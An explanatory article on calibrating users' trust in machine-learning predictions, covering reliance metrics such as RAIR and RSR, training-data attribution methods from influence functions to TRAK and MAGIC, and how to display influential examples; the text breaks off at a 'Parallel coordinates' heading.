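# Trust calibration in machine-learning predictions: showing training-data influence and measuring trust from the body

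## What is calibrated trust in a model's prediction?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a machine-learning model and how reliable the model is. It matters whenever a person decides whether to act on a model's prediction, as when a physician reads a suggested diagnosis or a bank employee reads a credit-risk score.

Models of this kind learn from labelled cases. To build one that detects fake hotel reviews, a developer collects several hundred reviews, marks each as genuine or fake, and runs an algorithm that picks up statistical patterns in the wording. Each marked review is a training example. The finished model assigns a label to a new review, and that label is its prediction. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used a model of this sort in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, and it was right 86% of the time. A user looking at a single prediction, however,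 has no direct way of knowing whether it is correct.

Researchers have proposed two ways to help calibrate a user's trust in a prediction. One shows the user the training examples that most influenced the prediction, roughly those whose removal would change it most. The other estimates the user's trust from bodily signals such as skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Both require first deciding how much trust is right and how to tell whether a user has it.

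### Trust and reliance

The standard definition of trust comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and other automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is an action, which here means following a model's predictions.

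Lee and See place trust and reliance at different points in a sequence. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't, and an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option available.

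In practice, there is a large gap between how much people say they trust a system and how much they rely on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and intended reliance with how often they followed an AI system's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A user's reported trust is therefore only a rough guide to what they will do, and it doesn't show whether they will be right to do it.

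### Why higher trust is not the goal

People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and Lee and See open with an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. With a model's predictions, overreliance means following a wrong prediction, and underreliance means rejecting a right one.

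Raising trust regardless of whether a prediction is correct tends to reduce underreliance but increase overreliance, because the user follows more correct predictions and more incorrect ones. Schemmer and colleagues point out that much earlier research nonetheless tried to maximise acceptance of advice. That goal made sense when the adviser had something to sell, but it makes much less sense when people use a model to improve their own decisions, because a user who accepts every prediction can never do better than the model alone.

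Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) show in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the same amount of reliance on the same model can lead to anywhere from 40% to 100% accuracy. In their example, a model is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a user follows seven of its predictions and overrides the other three. All ten final decisions are correct if the user overrides the model's three mistakes, but only four are correct if the user overrides three correct predictions.

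Now suppose that the user cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones and picks the seven at random. The expected accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58,$$

where the first term covers right predictions that the user follows and the second covers wrong ones that the user overrides. Accepting every prediction would have given 70%. So a user who follows a 70%-accurate model exactly 70% of the time, which looks like a perfect match, does worse than one who never questions it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this kind of comparison into its measure by scoring people against the payoff of a rational decision-maker who chooses between the human's answer and the AI's.

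### Overall calibration, case-by-case calibration and calibrated probabilities

A user's trust can match a model's average accuracy, which is overall calibration. It can also rise and fall with the model's reliability on each case. Lee and See use two terms for this finer matching. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it tracks a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. A user with good overall calibration but no resolution knows that the fake-review detector is right 86% of the time and is equally confident in every label it produces.

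Users can calibrate their trust case by case only to the extent that the model's errors follow a pattern a person could identify. Schemmer and colleagues call such errors systematic and the rest random. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the model if it is more accurate than the user, and never follow it if it is less accurate. A display of training examples can improve case-by-case calibration only if it helps the user spot some errors they would otherwise have missed. A display that doesn't do this can still change how often the user follows the model, but the change won't depend on whether the model's predictions are correct.

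"Calibrated" also has an unrelated technical meaning. Many models attach a probability to each prediction, and engineers call those probabilities calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that predictions with a stated confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time. This is a property of the model and doesn't depend on its users. Well-calibrated probabilities could help users calibrate their trust, but they don't guarantee it, and users may not notice when the probabilities are off. In the first experiment of *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), each of three groups saw a model whose stated confidence was well calibrated, too high, or too low. The groups' ratings of trust in the model's accuracy did not differ detectably (p = 0.33), although the groups did differ in how much their own accuracy improved.

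### Measuring reliance by asking twice

To test whether a user can tell right predictions from wrong ones, Schemmer and colleagues have the user answer without help, then show the model's prediction, then let the user answer again. The final answer alone is not enough, because a user who agrees with a correct prediction may have recognised that it was correct or may have held the same view all along. Psychologists had long used this procedure, called a "judge-advisor system", to study advice between people.

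Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the user's first answer agrees with the prediction, because the prediction then only confirms what the user thought. In a task with two possible answers, four outcomes remain.

| User's first answer | Model's prediction | User's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
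| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct resistance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarise them. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, is the share of correctable mistakes that the user corrected by switching:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user was first wrong, the model right, and the user switched}}{\text{all cases where the user was first wrong and the model right}}$$

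Relative self-reliance, or RSR, is the share of misleading predictions that the user withstood:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the user was first right, the model wrong, and the user kept the answer}}{\text{all cases where the user was first right and the model wrong}}$$

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. A user who always follows the model scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a user who never changes an answer scores the reverse. To score 1 on both, a user would have to always tell the model's correct advice from its incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues regard this as a theoretical limit, partly because nobody can detect random errors.

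Suppose a user is wrong and the model right in 20 cases, and the user switches to the model's answer in 12 of them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 12/20 = 0.6. In 10 other cases the user is right and the model wrong, and the user keeps the right answer in 7, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 7/10 = 0.7. The user makes 19 correct final decisions out of 30. A designer then adds a display, and the user now switches in 16 of the 20 cases but keeps the right answer in only 5 of the 10. RAIR rises to 0.8, RSR falls to 0.5, and the number of correct decisions rises to 21.

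Judged by accuracy, the display works. Yet the user has become worse at resisting errors, and the gain depends on the mix of cases. The change in correct decisions is the number of cases of each kind multiplied by the change in the matching ratio:

$$20 \times (+0.2) + 10 \times (-0.2) = +2$$

If the numbers were swapped, with 10 cases where the model could correct the user and 20 where it could mislead them, the same shift in behaviour would result in two fewer correct decisions. The mix would move in that direction if the model got worse after release or the user got better at the task. The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally serious. If leading a physician to abandon a correct cancer diagnosis does more harm than failing to correct a false alarm, the shift may do more harm than good even when it adds two correct decisions.

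The two ratios can show effects of a real display that a trust questionnaire misses. Schemmer and colleagues gave 199 participants 16 hotel reviews each, chosen so that the model was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the model's label, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had counted most towards it. RAIR was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it (p = 0.05), while RSR was 72% and 69%, a difference well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the model more often, since that would have lowered RSR significantly. This argument is weakened by the size of the groups, which were too small to rule out a drop in RSR of around ten points. More notably, behaviour differed between the groups but average reported trust barely did, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale without the highlighting and 4.40 with it.

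*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a more recent example of a summary score that could mislead. Adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised participants' overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, so the explanations gave no measurable help in catching errors. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes the opposite tradeoff: "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people stop and think before they accept advice, reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

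Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking people for an answer both before and after they see the model's output. They argue that in many real jobs nobody records an independent judgement first, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. If they do, the procedure would understate RAIR and overstate RSR compared with ordinary use. This should distort comparisons between two displays tested the same way less than the absolute figures.

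### Accuracy moves trust without any explanation

Users also form a view of a model from its track record, or from what someone tells them about it. Any test of a display has to allow for this. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, ran large randomised experiments with laypeople and found that both the accuracy stated in advance and the accuracy people observed for themselves affected trust, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with what people then observed. (They counted as trust both self-reports and how often people revised their predictions to match the model's, so their result covers reliance too.)

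In *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (2019), Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues measured how trust changed over repeated trials. Thirty participants played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. They could not see the glasses, only a warning light from a simulated monitor. In each trial, they decided whether to pass the glass or examine it, and then learned its true condition. Each participant completed 30 trials with each of seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. After five trials, average trust ratings already followed the order of the monitors' accuracy, and by trial 25 they had stabilized. Trust rose for monitors above about 70% accuracy and fell for those below.

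Participants' behaviour adjusted less readily. According to the line Yu and colleagues fitted to their data, participants who thought a monitor was right half the time still followed it in about 76% of trials. When participants gave a monitor the lowest trust rating, they followed it in about 47% of the last five trials. With the 30% monitor, they could have been right 70% of the time by always doing the opposite of what the light indicated.

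Stating a model's accuracy is a less precise way to calibrate trust. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, telling people the machine's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions even when the claimed figure was only 50%. Trust fell only slightly as the claimed figure dropped from 87% to 50%. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made stated accuracy easier to understand but did not necessarily improve reliance.

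All of this concerns overall calibration, because participants in the glass factory had no way to tell whether a particular warning was a false alarm. If participants in a study of a display also learn after each case whether the model was right, their trust will move towards the model's accuracy whatever the display shows. Separating the display's effect from that of the feedback requires a baseline group that gets the same feedback but no display.

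### Current practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies published since 2018 that used behavioural measures of appropriate reliance. Because it includes only such studies, it cannot show how many others rely on trust questionnaires alone. In 20 of the 22, participants made their decisions in two or more steps. Ten studies used RAIR and nine used RSR. Thirteen reported overreliance but only eight reported underreliance, so there is more evidence about people who follow wrong advice than about people who reject good advice. The most common measure, used in 16 studies, was the accuracy of final decisions, which in the worked example would have shown the gain of two but not the loss of resistance.

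Definitions of overreliance still vary. Ten studies took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on the prediction and the final decision. Under this view, a user who starts with a wrong answer, sees a wrong prediction and stays wrong has overrelied. RAIR and RSR exclude this case because the prediction did not change the user's decision. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical behaviour. Studies mostly used self-reported trust as a supplement, with five using a trust-in-automation questionnaire and four a simpler rating. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

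The choice of participants also limits these studies. Twenty of the studies recruited laypeople or crowd workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, and seven used a simulated AI system. Under Lee and See's definition, trust requires vulnerability, but a crowd worker who sorts hotel reviews for a few cents each risks very little by following a wrong prediction.

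## How can a prediction be traced to the training examples behind it?

A trained fake-review detector is a set of numbers called parameters, and each review in the training data shifted those numbers a little. Tracing a prediction back to the training data is called training data attribution. Attribution methods score every training example for a given prediction, and a display can then show users the examples with the highest scores.

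### Leave-one-out retraining

The most direct method is to delete one training example, retrain the model, and see what changes. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues, 2024) defines the example's score as the model's error on a test case when trained without the example, minus its error when trained with it. A test case here is any case whose prediction someone wants to explain. A positive score means the example reduced the model's error on that case.

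Scoring each training example's influence by retraining takes one training run per example. If a run takes five minutes and there are 50,000 images, the full set of scores takes about 174 days of computing. Most attribution methods try to estimate the scores without retraining.

Even exact leave-one-out scores can mislead. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, point out that when the data contain near copies, deleting one probably changes nothing, even if the copies together mattered a lot. If the detector learned from twenty almost identical fake reviews to treat a phrase as a sign of a fake, each review would score close to zero.

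### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique that statisticians had developed decades earlier for much smaller models. The technique calculates how a prediction would change if a training example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing the example.

The calculation uses the loss, its gradient and its Hessian. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is on example $z$. The gradient $\nabla L$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The Hessian $H$ is a table of how the slopes of the average training loss change as the parameters move, which describes the curvature of that loss. The higher the curvature, the more tightly the rest of the data constrain the parameters,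 and the less a small change to the training data moves them.

Training on $n$ examples picks the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The new best parameters minimise $R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, and since the slope at a minimum is zero, they satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

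Write the new parameters as $\hat\theta+\Delta$ and approximate the slopes near $\hat\theta$ by straight lines:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\left[H+\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta\approx 0.$$

The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. The term containing $\epsilon$ times $\Delta$ is the product of two small quantities, so it can go too. That leaves

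$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Each example carries a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The parameters then move by about $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated change in the model's error on the test case:

$$\text{change in test loss}\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

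A training example therefore scores high if it pushes the parameters hard, the other data do little to hold them in place, and the resulting shift strongly affects the prediction for this test case.

Papers use different sign conventions. Helpful examples have positive values in the formula above, which describes removing an example, but negative values in Koh and Liang's formula, which describes adding weight to one.

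The loss also depends on which label is treated as correct. A developer debugging a model usually knows the right label for the test case, but a user deciding whether to follow a prediction does not. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) computes the loss with the label the model predicted. A positive score then means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, so the top examples support the prediction whether it is right or wrong.

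The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the average loss, and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of a case's features into a probability, meets these conditions if its developer adds a standard penalty on large parameters. Deep neural networks generally don't, because their loss has many low points and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so Koh and Liang add a small constant to its diagonal, a step known as damping.

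The Hessian is also enormous. It has $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ parameters, so a model with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeated multiplications give a good approximation to $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$. They compute this approximation only once per prediction, after which each training example needs only its own gradient.

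Koh and Liang checked the estimates against actual retraining. For logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely for the 500 most influential images. They also tested a small neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, and the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the top 100 images.

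### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the model predicts the same number $\theta$ every time. With the loss $\frac12(\theta-y)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 6. The true value for the test case is 7, so the test loss is $\frac12(6-7)^2=0.5$.

The gradient for a value $y$ is $\theta-y$, which is −4 for the training example 10 and −1 for the test case. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by one when $\theta$ rises by one. Removing 10 should therefore move the mean by $\frac15\times(-4)=-0.8$ and change the test loss by $(-1)\times(-0.8)=+0.8$.

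In fact, removing the example moves the mean by −1.0, to 5, and raises the test loss by 1.5, to $\frac12(5-7)^2=2$. The estimate is too low for two reasons. First, removing one of five examples also removes a fifth of the curvature, so the mean moves further than the formula predicts. Dividing the estimated shift by the remaining four fifths gives the correct value, −0.8/0.8 = −1.0. Second, the formula treats the test loss as a straight line, but the loss gets steeper as the mean moves away from 7. With a thousand examples instead of five, both errors would be well under 1% of the effect.

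| Example removed | Distance from 7 | Shift in mean: estimated (exact) | Change in test loss: estimated (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | −0.8 (−1.0) | +0.8 (+1.5) |
| 8 | 1 | −0.4 (−0.5) | +0.4 (+0.625) |
| 6 | 1 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 4 | 3 | +0.4 (+0.5) | −0.4 (−0.375) |
| 2 | 5 | +0.8 (+1.0) | −0.8 (−0.5) |

The example 6 is as close to 7 as any other, but it has no influence because the mean stays at 6 without it. The examples 4 and 10 are equally far from 7 but have influence of opposite sign. The example 2 is the furthest from 7, and removing it would make the prediction exactly right.

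Garima and colleagues call examples that reduce the test loss proponents and those that increase it opponents. In a ranking from most positive to most negative, the strongest opponent comes last, and the examples that hardly matter are in the middle. To find these weak examples, a designer has to rank the scores by absolute value. A designer who instead takes the "least influential" examples from the bottom of the original ranking will show users the number 2, which by this estimate matters as much as the number 10. The choice of ranking affects any comparison of high-influence with low-influence examples, such as the one in a 2019 experiment on predicting water-pipe failures.

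The five estimated scores also add up to zero. This happens for any model at the exact minimum of its training loss, because the gradients of the training examples cancel there. Every prediction, even a correct one, then has equal supporting and opposing influence, so strong opponents alone are not a warning sign.

### Influence compared with similarity

In real models, too, the most similar training examples and the most influential ones can differ considerably. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and found training images of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, which a ranking by similarity would have missed. They trace the difference to two parts of the formula. One gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly, so outliers can have a large effect. The other, the Hessian, accounts for how strongly the rest of the data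 constrain the model's parameters.

How closely influence tracks similarity depends on the model. Koh and Liang examined one photograph of a fish that two models had classified correctly. For a support vector machine, a classifier that here compared images pixel by pixel, a training image's influence fell steadily with its distance from the photograph. For a neural network the link was much weaker, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise the fish were pictures of dogs. Those pictures may accurately reflect the training, but it is unclear how a user would interpret them.

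Another of their tests is closer to what a user might need. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing children from the data until only four were left, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. The cause was hard to find from the model's parameters, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang traced one of the wrong predictions, each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence on it as the next most influential patient. A physician who saw this would have good reason to doubt the prediction. However, Koh and Liang had created the problem themselves and knew what to look for.

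### Tracing the steps of training

The influence function starts from the finished model. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the training process instead. Models usually learn by gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss on some training data and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. If a step uses the single example $z$ with step size $\eta$, the loss on the test case falls by about

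$$\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, which means that learning from $z$ also helps with the test case. TracIn adds up these amounts over every step that used $z$. Apart from approximation error, the scores of all the examples sum to the total fall in test loss during training, whereas influence-function scores sum to zero.

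The two methods can therefore disagree about the same example. Suppose the model of the mean starts at $\theta=0$ and learns with a step size of 0.1. A first step on the example 2 reduces the test loss by about $0.1\times(-7)\times(-2)=1.4$, because any positive example moves $\theta$ from 0 towards 7. Once $\theta$ has reached 6, a step on the same example increases the loss by about 0.4. TracIn counts both effects, while the influence function measures only the effect at the end of training. TracIn also ignores how later steps amplify or undo each step's immediate effect, so its score does not estimate the effect of retraining without the example.

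*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the idealised version, which uses one example per step, unrealistic because training that way would be far too slow. In practice each step uses a batch, and TracIn divides the effect among the examples in it. Developers also don't normally save the parameters after every step, so the usual implementation sums over a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this shortcut may reduce accuracy.

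TracIn is good at finding mislabelled data. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked the training images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and one other method. All three methods used only the network's last layer. But a method that is good at finding bad labels may not be good at explaining a particular prediction.

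### TRAK and the test of removing random groups

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates a neural network with a model for which attribution is easy. A network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters near their final values, so TRAK treats the network as a logistic regression in which each example's features are its gradient. A random projection compresses the gradients from millions of numbers to a manageable length, and a standard formula for logistic regression then estimates each example's leave-one-out effect. TRAK repeats this for several models trained on random subsets of the data, averages the results, and sets small scores to zero.

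TRAK averages over models because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently, depending on the starting parameters and the order of the examples. TRAK estimates an example's average effect on models trained this way, and the effect on any one model may differ.

Park and colleagues also proposed a test for attribution methods that many later papers use. The test is to remove random groups of training examples, retrain the model, and check whether the summed attribution scores correctly rank the retrained models' outputs. The rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 if the scores are useless. In their own evaluation, they drew 100 random halves of the training data and trained five models on each. On CIFAR-10 and a language task, TRAK matched the accuracy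 of "datamodels", a method that may need tens or hundreds of thousands of trained models, using a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time.

### Models that predict from known examples

All these methods make estimates about a model that was not designed to be traced. Su, Li and Lease change the model instead in *Wrapper Boxes*. They train a neural network as usual, discard its final decision step, and keep the internal representation it has learned for each text. A simple classifier then makes the prediction from those representations, for example by finding the training texts closest to the new one and taking a vote among their labels. The examples that produced the vote are known exactly, and a display can show all of them.

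In tests on toxic speech and on whether one sentence follows from another, the simple classifier's accuracy was largely comparable to the original networks'. The difference was statistically significant in 12% to 27% of the comparisons, depending on the dataset, and some of these favoured the simple classifier.

The explanation applies only to the new classifier, whose predictions can differ from the original network's. It also covers only the last stage, because the network learned its representation from the whole training set, and the vote doesn't show which examples shaped that representation. A voting example's influence can also be small, because if it is deleted, the next closest text takes its place. Some of these classifiers use a great many examples, and Su and colleagues note that showing all of them may overwhelm the user, while showing only some makes the explanation incomplete.

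### How well do influence functions work in deep networks?

Koh and Liang got their encouraging neural-network result on a very small network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks by comparing estimated and actual effects for the 40 training images with the highest scores. On handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.87 for a network like Koh and Liang's but only 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a typical loss. For two test images from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations were below 0.15.

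Accuracy also depended on details that a user would never see. In a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common setting that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without it. Even within the small digit network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, so an influence display could be accurate for one prediction and poor for the next. The estimates in the small digit network were much better for the top-ranked training images than for lower-ranked ones, which is reassuring for displays that show only a few examples.

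In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found even worse agreement with retraining but drew a more favourable conclusion. They deleted random training images one at a time and retrained five kinds of network from scratch. The correlations between estimated and actual changes in test loss ranged from −0.55 to 0.45.

They then split the mismatch into five sources. The errors from the linear approximation and from shortcuts in handling the Hessian were small. Most of the mismatch arises because influence functions start from the finished model, because damping keeps the parameters close to where they are, and because the model had not fully converged. Retraining from scratch can end up at a quite different minimum of the loss, and training an unconverged model for longer improves its fit to all the other data, regardless of the missing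 example.

According to Bae and colleagues, influence functions instead estimate how the test loss changes when the trained model is pushed to fit one example less well, with penalties for any change in its other predictions and any large movement of its parameters. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. Influence estimates correlated with it at 0.81 to 0.99 across the same five networks.

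This keeps influence functions useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it helps less with a display that presents examples as the reason for a prediction. A user would probably take that to mean that the model would have predicted something else if it had not been trained on them. The scores describe how the existing model would respond to a small change, which in deep networks can be almost unrelated to the effect of training without those examples.

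### Why single examples are hard to measure

Some of the poor agreement comes from the retraining itself. Removing one photograph out of 1.2 million has little or no effect, and other changes can easily have a larger one. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes over all the data, overall accuracy barely changed, but the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. They suggest measuring the effect of groups of examples instead. The AI practitioners whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed and surveyed also generally preferred attribution to groups, which suits their work debugging models.

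Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that when training is random, part of the difference between two models has nothing to do with the data, and no attribution method can predict that part. TRAK deals with this by averaging over models, but a user looks at a prediction from one particular model. *MAGIC* therefore fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the same training set always gives the same model. Any change in the model after removing examples must then come from their removal.

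### Accuracy and cost in 2025 and 2026

With the randomness fixed, Ilyas and Engstrom compute the influence function exactly. Their method, MAGIC, works backward through the training run and adds up how each example's weight affected the result. They tested it by removing random 1% portions of the training data and comparing predicted losses with actual ones. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. The Gemma result covers only the data used for fine-tuning, which adapts an already trained model to a task. Each 1% portion of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, so these correlations don't directly measure the accuracy of a single image's score.

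MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, for every prediction it explains. For a single CIFAR-10 prediction, TRAK and a refined influence-function method called EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC. But they spend nearly all of that time on preparation that can be reused for later predictions, so they become faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 predictions. MAGIC would be impractical for a hospital that wanted to explain thousands of predictions, unless its model took very little computation to train. MAGIC also requires a training process in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so developers may have to modify theirs.

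Methods that follow the training run have also improved. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, although developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which rescales each step and carries over momentum from earlier ones. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its scores with the true effect of dropping one example from one step and replaying the rest of the run. For GPT-2, an early language model, the correction raised the rank correlation between scores and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest of three learning rates (which set the size of the training steps). For the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67.

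At higher learning rates the corrected scores were much worse, at 0.28 for Llama and 0.09 for a small image classifier that had reached 0.79 at its lowest rate. The approximation makes a small error at every step, and the error grows with the size of the step. Developers choose the learning rate to get a good model, so they may not be willing to lower it to make attribution more accurate.

### Language models

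Deng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 and Llama, like the one for Gemma, come from further training on fairly small datasets. Tracing an answer to the billions of words used in a language model's initial training is harder, and Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) call it an open problem in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They briefly train the model towards and away from a text it has generated, then check which training texts it now predicts better or worse.

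Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test of influence functions on text. They divided sentences into those with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or the two names in a fact, and those without it. They trained one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property. For test items that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

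With the largest collection, which had 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words), results varied widely by grammatical construction. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the property. For reflexives like "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while BM25, an ordinary keyword-search method, found them every time. For facts, the best influence method reached 35% on one collection and 26% on Wikipedia, but keyword search did worse.

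For one of the methods, Sindlinger and colleagues examined the other sentences in the top ten for facts from Wikipedia. About 66% mentioned only one of the two names, for example Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. These sentences may have affected the model, since removing all the fact-bearing sentences lowered accuracy on well-supported facts by only three or four percentage points. This suggests that models also learn facts, or make lucky guesses, from indirect evidence. However, some of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that favours very short texts. A user could not tell whether such a fragment was a real influence or a by-product of the method.

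The experiments used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including training and failed runs. The models were tiny by current standards, yet the researchers still scored only a sample of about five million sentences, not the full text. They cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases. Software for attribution at this scale exists, including *dattri-LLM* (2026), so the main obstacles are now the amount of computing required and the accuracy of the scores.

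Different methods can also pick different examples for the same prediction. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports the claim they want to make. A company could do the same when displaying training examples to users, choosing the method that makes its model's predictions look best supported. Users who saw only those examples would have no way to notice.

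## How can influential training examples be shown to users?

Each prediction from a model trained on 7,000 cases has 7,000 influence scores, but a user has time to look at perhaps ten examples. The designer therefore has to decide which examples to show, what to show about each, and how to draw the scores.

### Which examples, how many, and with which labels

An interface can show users the training examples that most strongly support a prediction. Wrong predictions have supporting examples too, so also showing the examples that most strongly oppose the prediction, or similar cases with a different label, gives users evidence to weigh against it.

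When thousands of training examples each contribute a little to a prediction, the ten most influential may account for only a few per cent of the total influence. Showing only those ten makes the prediction look as if it depended on them alone. The ten also aren't a representative sample, so if eight of the ten most influential water pipes burst, the pipe in question doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of bursting.

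True labels show how the examples turned out, and comparing them with the model's predictions shows how often the model gets such cases right. *Seeing is Believing* (2024), a study of scatterplots that analysed data from 71 participants, uses a separate plot for each. One plot colours the training data by actual class, and the other colours separate test data by predicted class, with the current case as a black dot. Using test data for the second plot makes sense because models usually do better on examples they have learned from. A scatterplot has room for only two features, though, so it leaves out most of what the model used.

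People can understand a photograph or a short text directly, but a row of numbers, such as a pipe's age, length and diameter, usually needs a chart.

### Parallel coordinates

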